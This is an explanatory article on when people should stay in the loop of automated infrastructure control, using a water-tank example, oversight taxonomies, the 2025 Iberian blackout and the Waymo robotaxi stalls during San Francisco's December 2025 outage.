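# Automated control of critical infrastructure: when people should stay in the loop and how to assess the effects on local communities

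## Control loops and the place of a person in them

Automated control of critical infrastructure is the use of devices and programs to run power grids, water systems, traffic networks and industrial plants. The devices measure what a physical system is doing and act on it, often faster than a person can. People set them up, watch them, or approve some of their actions. A system is critical if its failure endangers life or halts essential services. A control decision is any choice that changes the state of such a system, such as opening a valve or disconnecting a power line. The controller is whatever turns measurements into control decisions, and may be a relay, a computer program or a person. Engineers use the term "operational technology" for the computers and devices that monitor and drive physical equipment, to distinguish them from office computing.

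Most of this automation is old and does not use artificial intelligence. Float valves and electrical relays did the work before there were computers, and simple rules written by engineers still do much of it. Trained models and, more recently, AI agents have supplemented these older methods.

Operators and regulators disagree about which decisions need a person and what that person can add. Automated control is also disputed because the people affected by its decisions, such as cutting the power to a district or sending traffic down a particular street, usually had no part in its design. Resolving either dispute requires a clear account of what a controller does at each step and where a person could take part.

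### A tank held at three metres

The basic unit of automated control is the control loop. *Control Loop*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists its parts: sensors, a controller, actuators (such as valves, breakers and motors), and the signals that pass between them. The controller compares each sensor measurement with a set point, the value the operators want, and sends a command to the actuator. The actuator changes the process, the sensor returns the new measurement to the controller as feedback, and the cycle repeats.

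A simple example is a town's water tank, four metres deep with a floor of 50 square metres, which the operators want to keep filled to three metres. A pressure sensor at the bottom measures the level. A small industrial computer compares it with the three-metre set point and adjusts a motorised valve on the inlet pipe. Overnight the town draws 20 litres a second, the valve admits 20, and the level stays constant. At breakfast the draw rises to 30. If the valve setting did not change, the tank would lose 10 litres a second, so the level would drop by 72 centimetres an hour and the tank would be empty in a little over four hours.

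A very simple rule prevents this. For every centimetre that the level falls below three metres, the controller admits one more litre a second:

inflow = 20 + 100 × (3 − level)

with the inflow in litres a second and the level in metres. The level sinks until the inflow matches the new draw of 30, which happens at 2.9 metres, and it covers more than four-fifths of that distance in the first quarter of an hour. The tank then sits ten centimetres low for as long as the heavy draw lasts. If that matters, engineers add a second term that keeps growing while any error remains, so that the valve goes on opening until the level is back at three metres. They also have to avoid making the rule too aggressive. A controller that reacts strongly to a slow valve will overshoot, correct the overshoot too late, and set the level swinging.

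Suppose that, under the simple rule, the sensor sticks at 2.9 metres. The controller keeps admitting 30 litres a second. In the evening the draw falls back to 20, so the tank gains 72 centimetres an hour and overflows about an hour and a half later. The control-room screen shows 2.90 throughout. The valve and the program both work, and operators will see nothing wrong on the screen, however closely they watch it, because they and the controller depend on the same broken sensor. A separate float switch at 3.8 metres, wired straight to the inlet, would stop the filling after an hour and a quarter.

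### Four kinds of control decision

The float switch and the level controller close the same valve for different purposes, so it helps to sort control decisions by purpose and speed.

Protection prevents or limits damage and injury, usually by disconnecting or shutting down part of a system. It is not designed to make the system run well. The float switch is a slow example. On a power grid, a relay that detects a short circuit signals a breaker within milliseconds, and the breaker disconnects the faulty line within a small fraction of a second.

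Regulation keeps a measured quantity near its set point. The tank controller regulates the level in the tank. On a power grid, generators raise or lower their output over seconds as the frequency drifts from its standard 50 or 60 cycles a second.

Supervisory switching and dispatch work over minutes. A person or program decides which generators run and at what output, which lines carry the flow, and whether to fill the tank at night when electricity is cheap. The faster loops then maintain that arrangement. People in control rooms still do much of this work by hand. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes grid engineers who use forecasts, simulators and their own experience to deal with an overloaded line, but have little automated help in choosing a remedy. Railway dispatchers who reroute trains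 after a breakdown do a comparable job with more software support. The Swiss Federal Railways' control system, for instance, offers them alternative routes as traffic changes.

Allocating scarce service means choosing who goes without when there is not enough for everyone, over a period of minutes to days. In a drought, for example, a tank may be unable to maintain pressure in both districts it feeds, so someone has to decide which one gets water in the morning. Physical conditions limit how long that person has to decide, but they don't determine which district should get the water.

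These speeds apply best to power grids. Water levels change slowly, so a protective action that a grid needs within milliseconds can take an hour at a water tank. Air traffic spans an even wider range of timescales. As Leyli-abadi and colleagues note, planning starts years before a flight and continues until the aircraft is in the air, and tools that balance traffic up to seven days ahead leave people ample time to review the software's proposals.

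Load shedding, which means deliberately cutting off some electricity customers to keep the rest of the grid running, shows how the kinds can overlap. Generation and demand on a grid have to match from moment to moment. When generation falls short, the frequency drops, and if it drops far enough, power stations disconnect themselves to avoid damage, which deepens the shortage. Cutting demand stops the frequency from falling further. Automatic relays can do this in about a second by opening the breakers on certain feeders once the frequency crosses a threshold. (A feeder is a power line that supplies one group of customers, usually the smallest unit that operators can switch off remotely.) If the shortage develops more slowly and operators see it coming, they can order temporary cuts in one area after another.

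In both cases, customers lose power because a breaker opened. The relay's speed and purpose make its action a form of protection, but the action also determines which customers lose power. An engineer decided which feeders to connect to that relay, perhaps years earlier. Nobody decides during the emergency whether to cut power to a particular street, because that choice is already stored in a settings file.

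### Rules, trained models and agents

A person's ability to check a controller depends a good deal on how the controller acquired its behaviour. The fullest official account is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies from seven countries published in December 2025.

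Fixed logic consists of rules that engineers wrote. Examples include the tank formula, many of the safety systems that shut a plant down, and programs written in ladder logic, a graphical notation for if-then rules used on many industrial controllers. An engineer can read a rule and work out in advance what it will do for any measurement. The rule can still behave badly, as the stuck sensor showed, but the engineer can at least foresee this.

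A learned controller gets its behaviour from training on data. Engineers might train a model on two years of the town's water use so that it fills the tank ahead of the breakfast peak. It could easily beat the formula, since it can pick up patterns nobody would have thought to write down. But no line of code contains the rule, so engineers have to find out by testing what they could otherwise have read. CISA also warns that a model drifts, losing accuracy when conditions move away from those in its training data. A new housing estate on the edge of town would be enough to cause this.

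Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are trained to produce text in response to text. Their developers usually build in some randomness, so the same question can produce different answers. This variation is much less acceptable in a valve command than in a draft maintenance report.

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal through steps it chooses itself. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026) covers agents built around a language model, with tools, outside data, memory and a planning process attached. It distinguishes them from ordinary language-model systems by their ability to pursue loosely specified objectives and to make and act on long-term plans. Some also create further agents to handle parts of the job. According to the US National Security Agency (2026), conventional generative AI typically needs a human to validate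 its output, whereas developers design agents to operate autonomously.

An agent told to keep the town supplied at the lowest electricity cost might look up tariffs, read the weather forecast, lower the tank's set point for the night and reschedule a pump repair. An engineer can review the formula by reading one line, but cannot list the agent's actions beforehand. In practice, the agent's tools and permissions limit what it can do to the tank.

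One system can combine any of these types. For example, an agent could choose the set point, a trained model could forecast demand, and the old formula could still control the valve.

### Where each type sits in a plant

CISA and its partners use the Purdue model to show where AI appears in operational technology. This long-established model sorts a plant's equipment into levels, from the pipes and wires up to the business office.

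| Level | Equipment | Uses of AI in the agencies' guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Source of data for training models and spotting deviations |
| 1: local controllers | Programmable logic controllers, remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance load or maintain a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Control and display systems for one process or line | Models that find early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
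| 3: site-wide supervision | Production management systems, archives of plant data | Forecasts of maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office and company-wide systems | Language models and agents for workflow; joint analysis of plant and office data, including threat detection |

Predictive models typically belong to levels 0 to 3 and language models to levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. Protection and regulation happen at the lowest levels, and supervisory switching happens at the middle levels. Allocation tends to span more than one level, with a policy written in an office and an order carried out in a control room.

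The table is a good guide to 2026, but it doesn't show how widely each use has been adopted, because the agencies mixed established uses with potential ones and gave no counts of installed systems. It is still fairly clear that nearly everything in the right-hand column classifies, forecasts or advises, while fixed logic operates most valves and breakers. The exception is level 1, where a small model may itself balance load or hold a process in a safe state.

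One practical reason for this is that AI systems may be too slow or too irregular for the strict timing of a control loop. Partly for that reason, the agencies advise against giving AI much active control without a person in the loop. But the boundary is not stable. CISA reports that vendors are building models, such as ones that predict grid frequency, directly into their devices, and it expects later devices to include AI that modifies the control itself. A utility could end up with a learned controller at level 1 by replacing an old device with its current version.

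### In, on, in command of and out of the loop

A person can have several roles in controlling the tank's level. They can act as the controller and turn the valve by hand, approve each valve movement before the controller makes it, or watch the level on a screen and step in when it looks wrong. A person also chose the three-metre target.

*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) gives the clearest current definitions of these positions for critical infrastructure. Its definitions are worth using because other writers use the same words loosely.

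| Arrangement | What defines it | The person's role | Uses that Sharma and Pursiainen suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out of the loop | The system acts without routine human involvement, within preset safety limits and with a fallback | None | Load balancing within milliseconds; stopping a cascade of electrical failures |
| On the loop | The system acts by itself while a person watches and can interrupt, override or take back control | Supervisor | Steady operation; predictive maintenance |
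| In the loop | The action cannot happen until a person approves it | Gatekeeper | Restoring service; reconfiguring a network |
| In command | People set the goals, safety limits, rules and thresholds for escalation within which the system acts | Policy-maker | Crises and disaster recovery |

A fallback, in the first row, is the simpler mode or safe state to which a system reverts when its normal controller fails.

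Sharma and Pursiainen mainly emphasize the difference between being in the loop and being on it. A person in the loop is a gatekeeper whose approval is part of the decision, while a person on the loop is a supervisor who can only override the system. In practice, the difference shows when the person does nothing, because the system then carries on under a supervisor but takes no action under a gatekeeper.

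Listing being in command alongside the other three arrangements can mislead, because it concerns the rules for a whole class of actions and so can accompany any of them. Even a protection relay that acts faster than any person could has a threshold that someone chose. Sharma and Pursiainen allow for this by treating the four as ideal types that a real system will combine or switch between. The tank would combine all four on an ordinary day. A float switch works with nobody in the loop, an operator watches the level controller, a refill after a burst main needs the operator's approval, and the water company fixed the set point and wrote the drought plan.

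The paper is conceptual. Sharma and Pursiainen matched arrangements to tasks using earlier literature, standards and argument, and did not test whether supervisors in a control room catch a misread anomaly. So the definitions are more secure than the last column of the table. Predictive maintenance, for example, is an odd fit there because a program that tells a crew to inspect a pump has taken no physical action that anyone could override.

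Official usage is looser. CISA's guidance uses "human-in-the-loop" for AI recommendations that pass through a plant's normal procedure for approving changes, which is a gate in the strict sense. It also uses the term for safety thresholds and extra sensor readings that create points where a person can intervene. If the system carries on when nobody intervenes, Sharma and Pursiainen would call the person "on the loop". Two utilities could therefore both report a human in the loop and mean quite different things.

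### Ten levels and four stages

The attempt to grade the relation between person and machine is much older than the current wave of AI. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, were studying remotely operated underwater vehicles, with arms and sensors that a distant operator had to direct through a computer. Their scale of ten levels became the standard reference. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, later restated it, and in that version it runs roughly as follows:

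1. The computer gives no help, and the person decides and does everything.
2. The computer lays out all the options.
3. It narrows them to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It allows the person a limited time for a veto, then acts.
7. It acts, and always tells the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and tells the person only on request.
9. It acts, and tells the person only if its own program calls for that.
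10. It decides and acts with no reference to the person.

At level 5, the person is in the loop. At level 6, the person is on the loop, and this is also true at level 7 if they can still undo what the computer did. From level 8 upwards, the person is out of the loop for practical purposes. The scale does not cover being in command, because it describes how a single decision is made and not who wrote the rules for it.

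The ten levels are more detailed than the four arrangements, but they combine several different things in one scale. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how much the computer has narrowed the choices before the person sees them, while levels 7 to 9 differ mainly in what the person finds out afterwards. A single number also leaves out which part of the work the computer has taken over.

Parasuraman and colleagues addressed the last of these problems by dividing the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree, so a system is described by four values instead of one. The protection relay is highly automated at all four stages. The maintenance program, which was hard to place among the oversight arrangements, is easy to describe in these terms because it gathers and analyses information automatically, proposes a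 decision, and leaves the action to a crew.

The stages also help distinguish tools that would otherwise look alike. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe GridOptions, which they call the first AI-based decision-support tool in the control room of a transmission operator, a company that runs a high-voltage grid. It gives the engineer several possible remedies, with the evidence for and against each. A more conventional tool would recommend one remedy, which the engineer would accept or reject. Both tools automate much of the analysis and leave the final decision to the engineer, so the engineer is "in the loop" with either. But the conventional tool completes most of the decision stage before the engineer sees anything, while GridOptions leaves most of that stage to the engineer. Its designers meant this to reduce both blind acceptance and blanket distrust.

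Shneiderman (2020) objects to grading automation on a single scale. He rejects the assumption behind the 1978 scale that every step towards automation is a step away from human control. He treats the two as separate dimensions and argues that designers should aim for a high level of both. The tank example supports this view. Its level controller runs without help, yet the operator can see what it is doing, change the set point or take over the valve, and has hours in which to do so. If the sensor sticks, the degree of automation stays the same, but the operator loses most of that control.

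Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with automation, criticise these models on more empirical grounds. They agree with David Kaber, a fellow researcher, that models based on a theory of how people process information may not describe what operators do in complex systems, and that the models' predictions often fail to match what happens in real control rooms. They want research to move from artificial laboratory tasks to the problems that designers of working plants face. This seems a good reason to use levels and stages as a vocabulary for describing a design, and to be wary of predictions of human performance based on them.

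### Thirty seconds to object

For example, a program may detect an overloaded power line and propose disconnecting a feeder to relieve it. The proposal appears on the operator's screen with a 30-second countdown, and the breaker opens unless the operator objects in time.

By the definitions, this is a human on the loop, because the action can happen without approval. On the ten-level scale it is level 6. In 1978 that level meant that the computer informed the person in plenty of time to stop the action, but by 2000 it meant that the person had a restricted time to veto it. Thirty seconds could be either, depending on the operator's situation. If the operator is already looking at the overloaded line, has nothing else to deal with and needs 20 seconds to judge the proposal, the countdown is nearly as good as a request for approval. If two proposals arrive together, the same operator would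 finish judging the second at 40 seconds, ten seconds after the breaker has opened. If ten arrive together, as they might in a storm, nine go through without proper examination. An operator who has left the room is out of the loop, but the system's records will still show that nobody objected.

### Approval without time to check

A system that waits for an operator's approval can still leave the operator too little time to check its plan. Suppose a program responds to a blackout with a plan of 40 switching steps to restore supply, and the operator has two minutes to approve it before the chance to use it passes. If checking one step against the network diagram takes 15 seconds, checking the whole plan would take ten minutes. The operator can check only eight steps and would have to take the other 32 on trust to approve the plan in time.

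This is a human in the loop beyond any argument, level 5 on the scale. What the approval is worth depends on whether it separates good plans from bad ones, and a little arithmetic shows how. Let p be the share of the program's plans that are sound, c the share of faulty plans that the operator catches, and f the share of sound plans that the operator wrongly refuses. Then

share of approved plans that are sound = p(1 − f) / [p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − c)]

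Suppose 95 plans in 100 are sound. An operator who has enough time, catches four faulty plans in five and wrongly refuses one sound plan in twenty raises the share of sound plans among those approved to about 99 per cent. An operator with no time to check anything is as likely to refuse a sound plan as a faulty one, so the share stays at 95 per cent. This is true whether the operator approves every plan or refuses half of them, and the refusals only leave people without power for longer.

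Even then, the approval button gives the operator real but crude control. The operator may know something that affects the whole plan, for example that a repair crew is still working on one of the lines, and can reject the plan for that reason without reading any of its 40 steps. However, the operator still cannot find a single bad step among them.

An attentive operator with a veto, who is merely on the loop, may have more influence over the outcome than an operator whose signature the system requires. Which of them has more depends on how long a proper check takes compared with the time available, how many other demands arrive in that time, whether the operator has any information that did not come through the controller, and what happens if the operator stays silent. The labels "in the loop" and "on the loop" indicate only the last of these, and a number from one to ten is no more informative.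 The tank operator approves nothing and spends most of the shift watching a figure that hardly changes. But with a second gauge on the tank and more than an hour before it overflows, that operator has a better chance of preventing the accident than the grid operator has of finding a fault in step 31.

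## When a person is too slow to help

Whether a person can prevent an accident depends first on a comparison between two lengths of time. The time budget runs from the first detectable sign of trouble to the moment when action comes too late. Everything the person has to do must fit inside it:

detection + diagnosis + decision + execution < time budget

Detection ends when the person notices the sign, diagnosis ends when they understand what is wrong, and decision ends when they choose a remedy. Execution ends when the remedy takes physical effect, so it includes the drive to the valve and the minute the valve takes to close. If the four stages together take longer than the time available, the person cannot prevent the harm, though they may still limit its consequences.

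A time budget depends partly on physics and partly on what people choose to measure. With a second gauge on the water tank, the budget for the stuck sensor is about an hour and a half. An operator might take ten minutes to notice that the gauges disagree, fifteen to work out which one is wrong, one to decide what to do, and thirty to get somebody to the valve, which leaves more than half an hour to spare. Without the second gauge, the water rises at the same speed, but the first detectable sign is water running down the outside of the tank, so the budget is zero.

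### One hertz in a second and a half

Power grids have some of the shortest budgets. Suppose that a grid supplying 30 gigawatts (GW) suddenly loses power stations producing 2.5 GW. Customers go on drawing the same power, and for the first moments the difference comes out of the spinning generators, which slow down. How quickly they slow depends on the energy in their rotating parts. Engineers express this as the inertia constant, the number of seconds for which the stored energy alone could supply the system's full output. With an inertia constant of 3 seconds, this grid stores 90 gigawatt-seconds. Its frequency starts to fall at a rate of

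lost power × nominal frequency / (2 × inertia constant × system size)

which for a 50-hertz grid is

(2.5 × 50) / (2 × 3 × 30) ≈ 0.7 hertz per second.

The 2 is there because the energy of a rotating mass varies with the square of its speed, so a 1 per cent loss of speed releases about 2 per cent of the energy. At this rate the frequency drops from 50 hertz to 49 in about 1.4 seconds, by which time an operator would barely have noticed the alarm. Grids in continental Europe begin automatic load shedding at roughly 49 hertz.

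The formula gives only the initial rate at which frequency falls. Frequency soon falls less steeply because other generators raise their output and many motors draw less power as they slow, but those responses are automatic too. More inertia would still not give a person enough time to act, since doubling the inertia constant to 6 seconds only extends the 1.4 seconds to 2.9.

### Seventy-eight seconds in Spain

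At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the power systems of continental Spain and Portugal collapsed, and more than 50 million people lost electricity. The official investigation is the *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission system operators. The panel, whose 49 members came from grid operators and regulators across the continent, found no single cause, but it identified the problem as excessively high voltage, which had never before caused a blackout on the European system.

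Voltage on a grid depends largely on reactive power, the part of an alternating current's power that flows back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing work. Absorbing reactive power lowers the local voltage, and producing it raises the voltage. Long lines carrying little current produce reactive power. When the voltage is high, operators connect shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power.

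In the half hour before the collapse, power and voltage on the grid oscillated twice. Operators in Spain and France damped the oscillations by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, but this also raised the voltage, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, which draws on the final report. By 12:32 the grid appeared stable, with voltages on the 400 kilovolt (kV) network below 420 kV, but it collapsed less than a minute and a half later.

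| Time | Seconds elapsed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | 0 | Voltages begin to climb at many points; large renewable plants start cutting output, by about 500 megawatts (MW) in all |
| 12:32:57 | 57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | 76 | 727 MW disconnect near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | 77–78 | Another 928 MW disconnect across several provinces |
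| 12:33:19 | 79 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | 81 | The last alternating-current lines to France open |
| 12:33:24 | 84 | The direct-current link to France shuts down |

The three big disconnections total about 2 GW. Power Magazine's total of more than 2.5 GW appears to include the earlier cuts in output. The frequency example doesn't describe this event, although either figure is close to the loss in that example. Spain and Portugal were still running in step with the whole continental grid when the generation was lost, and frequency was not the first thing to fail. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the panel's finding that even significantly higher inertia would not have kept the peninsula in step.

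Spain's shunt reactors could have absorbed more reactive power. According to ENTSO-E, about 58 per cent of their capacity was in service at 12:32. Operators had disconnected some of the rest minutes earlier, when the oscillations drove the voltage low. They switched reactors by hand, which took longer than the time left. Even if somebody had detected the voltage rise at 12:32:00, they would have had 57 seconds for diagnosis, decision and execution before the first big disconnection.

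Operators were also working with out-of-date information. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) counts more than a hundred manual switching actions affecting voltage that morning. In one burst, operators took 17 reactors out of service and put five lines back within ten minutes. The programs that control rooms use to assess what could go wrong next typically run every five to fifteen minutes, so after such a burst their latest results describe the grid as it was before the changes. The review notes, however, that the public reports do not document which tools the Spanish control room had. EPRI, an American research institute, did this work for Iberdrola and Endesa, two power companies with a stake in the dispute over blame. The count of switching actions is less open to suspicion because EPRI adapted it from ENTSO-E's factual report.

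It is harder to know whether automatic reactors would have saved the grid. According to EPRI, 35 similar devices switched automatically in quick succession during a seven-second fault in Sweden in 2022 and helped to prevent a collapse. But Red Eléctrica (2025), which runs Spain's transmission grid, argued that reactors are static devices and cannot replace the continuous control that power stations should have provided. The panel partly supports this. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025), since updated with the panel's findings, reports that manual control was too slow for the final 38 seconds, when only fast-acting equipment, such as generators that adjust to voltage automatically, could have held the voltage down. Automatic reactors would probably have had to act before then to do much good.

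### Relays that met the deadline

Slow human response was only part of the problem, because the cascade itself was automatic. The relays that disconnected the generators acted within their time limits, and each disconnection made the situation worse.

Just before the Granada transformer tripped, the generation behind it was supplying 355 MW and absorbing 165 megavars of reactive power. The relay removed both, and because less reactive power was being absorbed, the voltage rose further. That brought other plants' relays closer to their thresholds, and the next ones tripped. This feedback pushed the voltage further from its normal value, unlike the feedback in the tank, which pulls the level back towards its set point.

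Most of the wind and solar plants could not counteract this. Spanish rules at the time required them to absorb reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. When the large plants cut their output by about 500 MW in the first 48 seconds, they absorbed roughly 100 megavars less, just as the grid needed more absorption.

Other settings were clearly wrong. The panel found overvoltage relays with thresholds below the required limits, and some that tripped without the delay needed to let a brief spike pass. Even correct settings left almost no margin. Spain allowed its 400 kV network to reach 435 kV at times, while generators were required to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. Elsewhere in Europe, the normal ceiling is 420 kV.

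The first trip happened at a voltage below all of these figures. Albustami and Taha report 417.9 kV on the 400 kV side at Granada immediately beforehand. Control rooms generally monitor voltage on the transmission side, but overvoltage relays often measure it elsewhere, inside a plant or on the far side of a transformer, where it may already be too high. An operator could therefore have seen an acceptable voltage seconds before a relay responded to an excessive one elsewhere, much as the tank operator saw a steady 2.90.

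Automatic load shedding then operated as designed but failed. The panel confirmed that the relays in both countries met their requirements. Engineers had built the defence plans mainly for falling frequency, and the scheme was fast enough for that, but this was a different kind of emergency. Disconnecting customers also lightens the load on the lines, and EPRI warns that this tends to raise the voltage further where it is already too high.

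According to Power Magazine, the panel wants grid operators to switch the reactors automatically. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) words the recommendation more mildly, saying that experts should analyse such situations in detail and consider a common European approach where appropriate. There is some case for the milder wording, because automatic switching needs careful design. A scheme that reacts too readily can keep switching back and forth, like the aggressive rule for the tank valve. Still, France uses automatic switching on about half of its equipment of this type, so the technique is hardly experimental.

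The panel also wants generators to respond to voltage directly wherever possible, and grid operators to check everyone's relay settings. Spain has started on the first of these. According to *Red Eléctrica habilita ya 15 GW de renovables* (Acosta, 2026), by the end of October 2026 Red Eléctrica had enabled 15 GW of renewable plants for voltage control, a little under half of the 32.5 GW that could provide it.

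### Seven thousand dark traffic lights

In Spain, the physical process moved too fast for people to act in time. In San Francisco, eight months later, each decision was easy and a person could have made it in time, but too many came at once.

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of the city, and traffic lights went dark while Waymo's driverless taxis were on the streets. Their software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but when its confidence is low it may send a request for a remote worker to confirm its interpretation of the scene. The worker is then a human in the loop for that crossing, but only gives advice and doesn't drive the car.

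The arrangement worked at first. According to hearing testimony in The Voice of San Francisco, the cars treated the first dark intersections as four-way stops and drove on, but by evening the number of checks had overloaded the system. Waymo's account from that week, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, states that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and that a spike in requests created a backlog. Cars waiting for an answer stood still, some of them at intersections. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials later cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. At the same hearing, a city supervisor showed video of fire engines and buses stuck behind the cars.

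It is less clear how often the cars held up emergency crews. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that a company representative told the state regulator it happened in a "small number of instances". During the outage, the mayor had heard enough reports to call Waymo's chief executive and ask for the cars to be taken off the streets. Waymo paused the service, had its cars pull over, and brought them back to its depots in waves. The surge also delayed answers on Waymo's hotline for police and fire crews, the people best placed to report a blocked street.

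Slow connections were not the cause, at least in normal conditions. Waymo (2026) puts the typical one-way delay between car and remote worker at 150 milliseconds within the United States and 250 from abroad. In February 2026 the company had about 70 such workers on duty worldwide for a fleet of some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. That is ample if cars seldom need help, but outsiders cannot tell how often they do. According to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), none of the seven driverless-vehicle companies that answered a US senator's inquiry disclosed how often their remote staff step in.

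Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. That seems right about the queue but less convincing about the fallback, which is what a car does while it waits for help. A car that stops in a traffic lane needs help much sooner than one that first pulls over to the kerb, because it starts causing problems for other road users almost at once. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who works on automated driving, argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a vehicle may deserve a lower grade on the industry's scale of automation if it simply pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not.

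After this failure, Waymo changed the rule that generated the confirmation requests. It had introduced the checks as a precaution early in its deployment, when the fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages. An update now gives every car information about regional power cuts so that it can cross dark junctions more decisively and ask for confirmation less often. For dark traffic lights this is sensible, given how many junctions the cars had already crossed safely. Waymo also promised better emergency procedures and closer coordination with the city.

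### Forty reviewers and two hundred requests a minute

Waymo has not published enough information to reconstruct its queue, but a hypothetical example shows how quickly a backlog can grow. In this example, 40 reviewers each take 30 seconds to check a request, so together they clear 80 a minute. On a normal day, 60 requests arrive each minute and nobody waits long. If something affects every machine in the area and 200 requests arrive each minute, the backlog grows by 120 a minute.

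backlog = (arrivals per minute − clearances per minute) × minutes

After ten minutes, (200 − 80) × 10 = 1,200 requests are waiting. If the reviewers take them in order, the last one waits another 1,200 / 80 = 15 minutes, even though each check still takes 30 seconds. During the surge, nearly every request in the queue would exceed a two-minute budget, although a designer who had timed one reviewer with one request would have concluded that a person could easily meet it.

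The delay also outlasts the surge. If arrivals drop back to 60 a minute after those ten minutes, the reviewers reduce the backlog by only 20 a minute and need an hour to clear it. This calculation assumes that waiting requests do not create new ones, but in San Francisco some stranded robotaxis blocked others, so one unanswered question could produce a second. Smith suggests, though he says he is speculating, that poor methods of sorting and assigning requests may have made the delays worse than a staff shortage alone would explain. Reviewers should first help a car that is blocking five others, but a system that treats each car separately cannot identify it.

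Keeping up with 200 requests a minute would take 100 reviewers, of whom 70 would have nothing to do on a normal day. Reducing the number of questions is often cheaper. If four in five requests are the same question, one person can answer it for the whole district ("treat dark lights as four-way stops until the power returns"), and the reviewers can easily handle the remaining 40 a minute. But nobody then checks the individual junctions, including the occasional one where a police officer is directing traffic.

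Requests for human help are hard to plan for because they are not independent. Ordinary uncertainty has many unrelated causes and averages out across a fleet or network, but a blackout, storm or bad software update can lead every controller to request help within the same 15 minutes. Average workload is therefore a poor guide to whether a person will be available during these events.

### The argument from speed

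People who favour automatic action often appeal to cases like the falling frequency. Set out in full, their argument runs as follows:

1. In some emergencies, the time budget is shorter than the time a person needs.
2. An automatic device can detect the trouble and act within the budget.
3. The device's action will, on the whole, do less harm than waiting for a person.
4. Nobody can lengthen the budget enough at a reasonable cost.
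5. Therefore, in those emergencies, the device should act without waiting for approval.

It is hard to dispute that people are too slow to respond to short circuits and sudden losses of generation. The claim is weaker when applied to a whole system instead of a particular emergency. Spanish operators could do almost nothing at 12:33, but the voltage had begun to vary noticeably by 10:30, and around then an overvoltage disconnected a large customer. EPRI faults the operators for not running the grid more cautiously from that point, for example by starting hydroelectric units that help control voltage. Its sponsors would like that conclusion, and EPRI does not know everything the control room knew. Still, the operators had about two hours to make such a change, which is far longer than 57 seconds.

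Vendors can usually show easily that a device can act in time, but that is little evidence that the action helps. Spain's overvoltage and load-shedding relays were all quick enough, but they existed to protect equipment, and a trip that protects one plant can harm the grid. The claim that waiting for a person does more harm than acting automatically therefore needs its own evidence, preferably from simulations that include the other relays on the grid. In San Francisco, by contrast, waiting for a person did more harm than letting the car cross.

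Ways to give people more time to act get too little attention. A grid that stays further below its voltage limits gives operators longer before anything trips, as EPRI states explicitly. A bigger tank, a battery, or a car that waits at the kerb also gives people more time. These measures cost money or reduce convenience, and no realistic version of them would let a person respond in time to a short circuit. For slower problems, though, a utility can often choose between adding margin and automating the decision. It may overlook the first option if it only hears the argument that people are too slow.

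### Choosing the settings beforehand

A natural objection is that this argument shows only that the execution has to be automatic. On this view, people remain in command because they can still choose the thresholds, the list of feeders and the limits long before the emergency, with all the time they need.

The objection understates what the machine takes over, since a protection relay handles detection, diagnosis and decision as well as execution. People still set the rule. With this correction the objection is sound, and it is the best reply to anyone who thinks that nobody can control a fast system. Waymo's response to bad weather illustrates this. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several of the company's cars got stuck on flooded streets in mid-November 2026, and that it suspended service afterwards. When more storms approached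 a few days later, Waymo stopped all service in the city from four in the morning, before they arrived (Barmann, 2026, *Monday Morning Headlines*). With a weather forecast, people had hours to make a decision that a car at the edge of a flooded street has to make in seconds.

One limit of choosing in advance is that extra time does not help people prepare for an emergency nobody has imagined. The engineers who wrote the Spanish defence plans had plenty of time, but they prepared for falling frequency because that was the danger they knew.

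Nobody chose the settings as a whole, either. Grid operators, plant owners and the makers of rooftop solar equipment each chose some of them, and no one controlled how the devices would behave together. In several cases, the settings that governed how conventional power stations supported the voltage seem to have been the manufacturer's defaults. The panel's recommendation that grid operators verify protection settings across many owners is an attempt to put someone in charge of that combined behavior.

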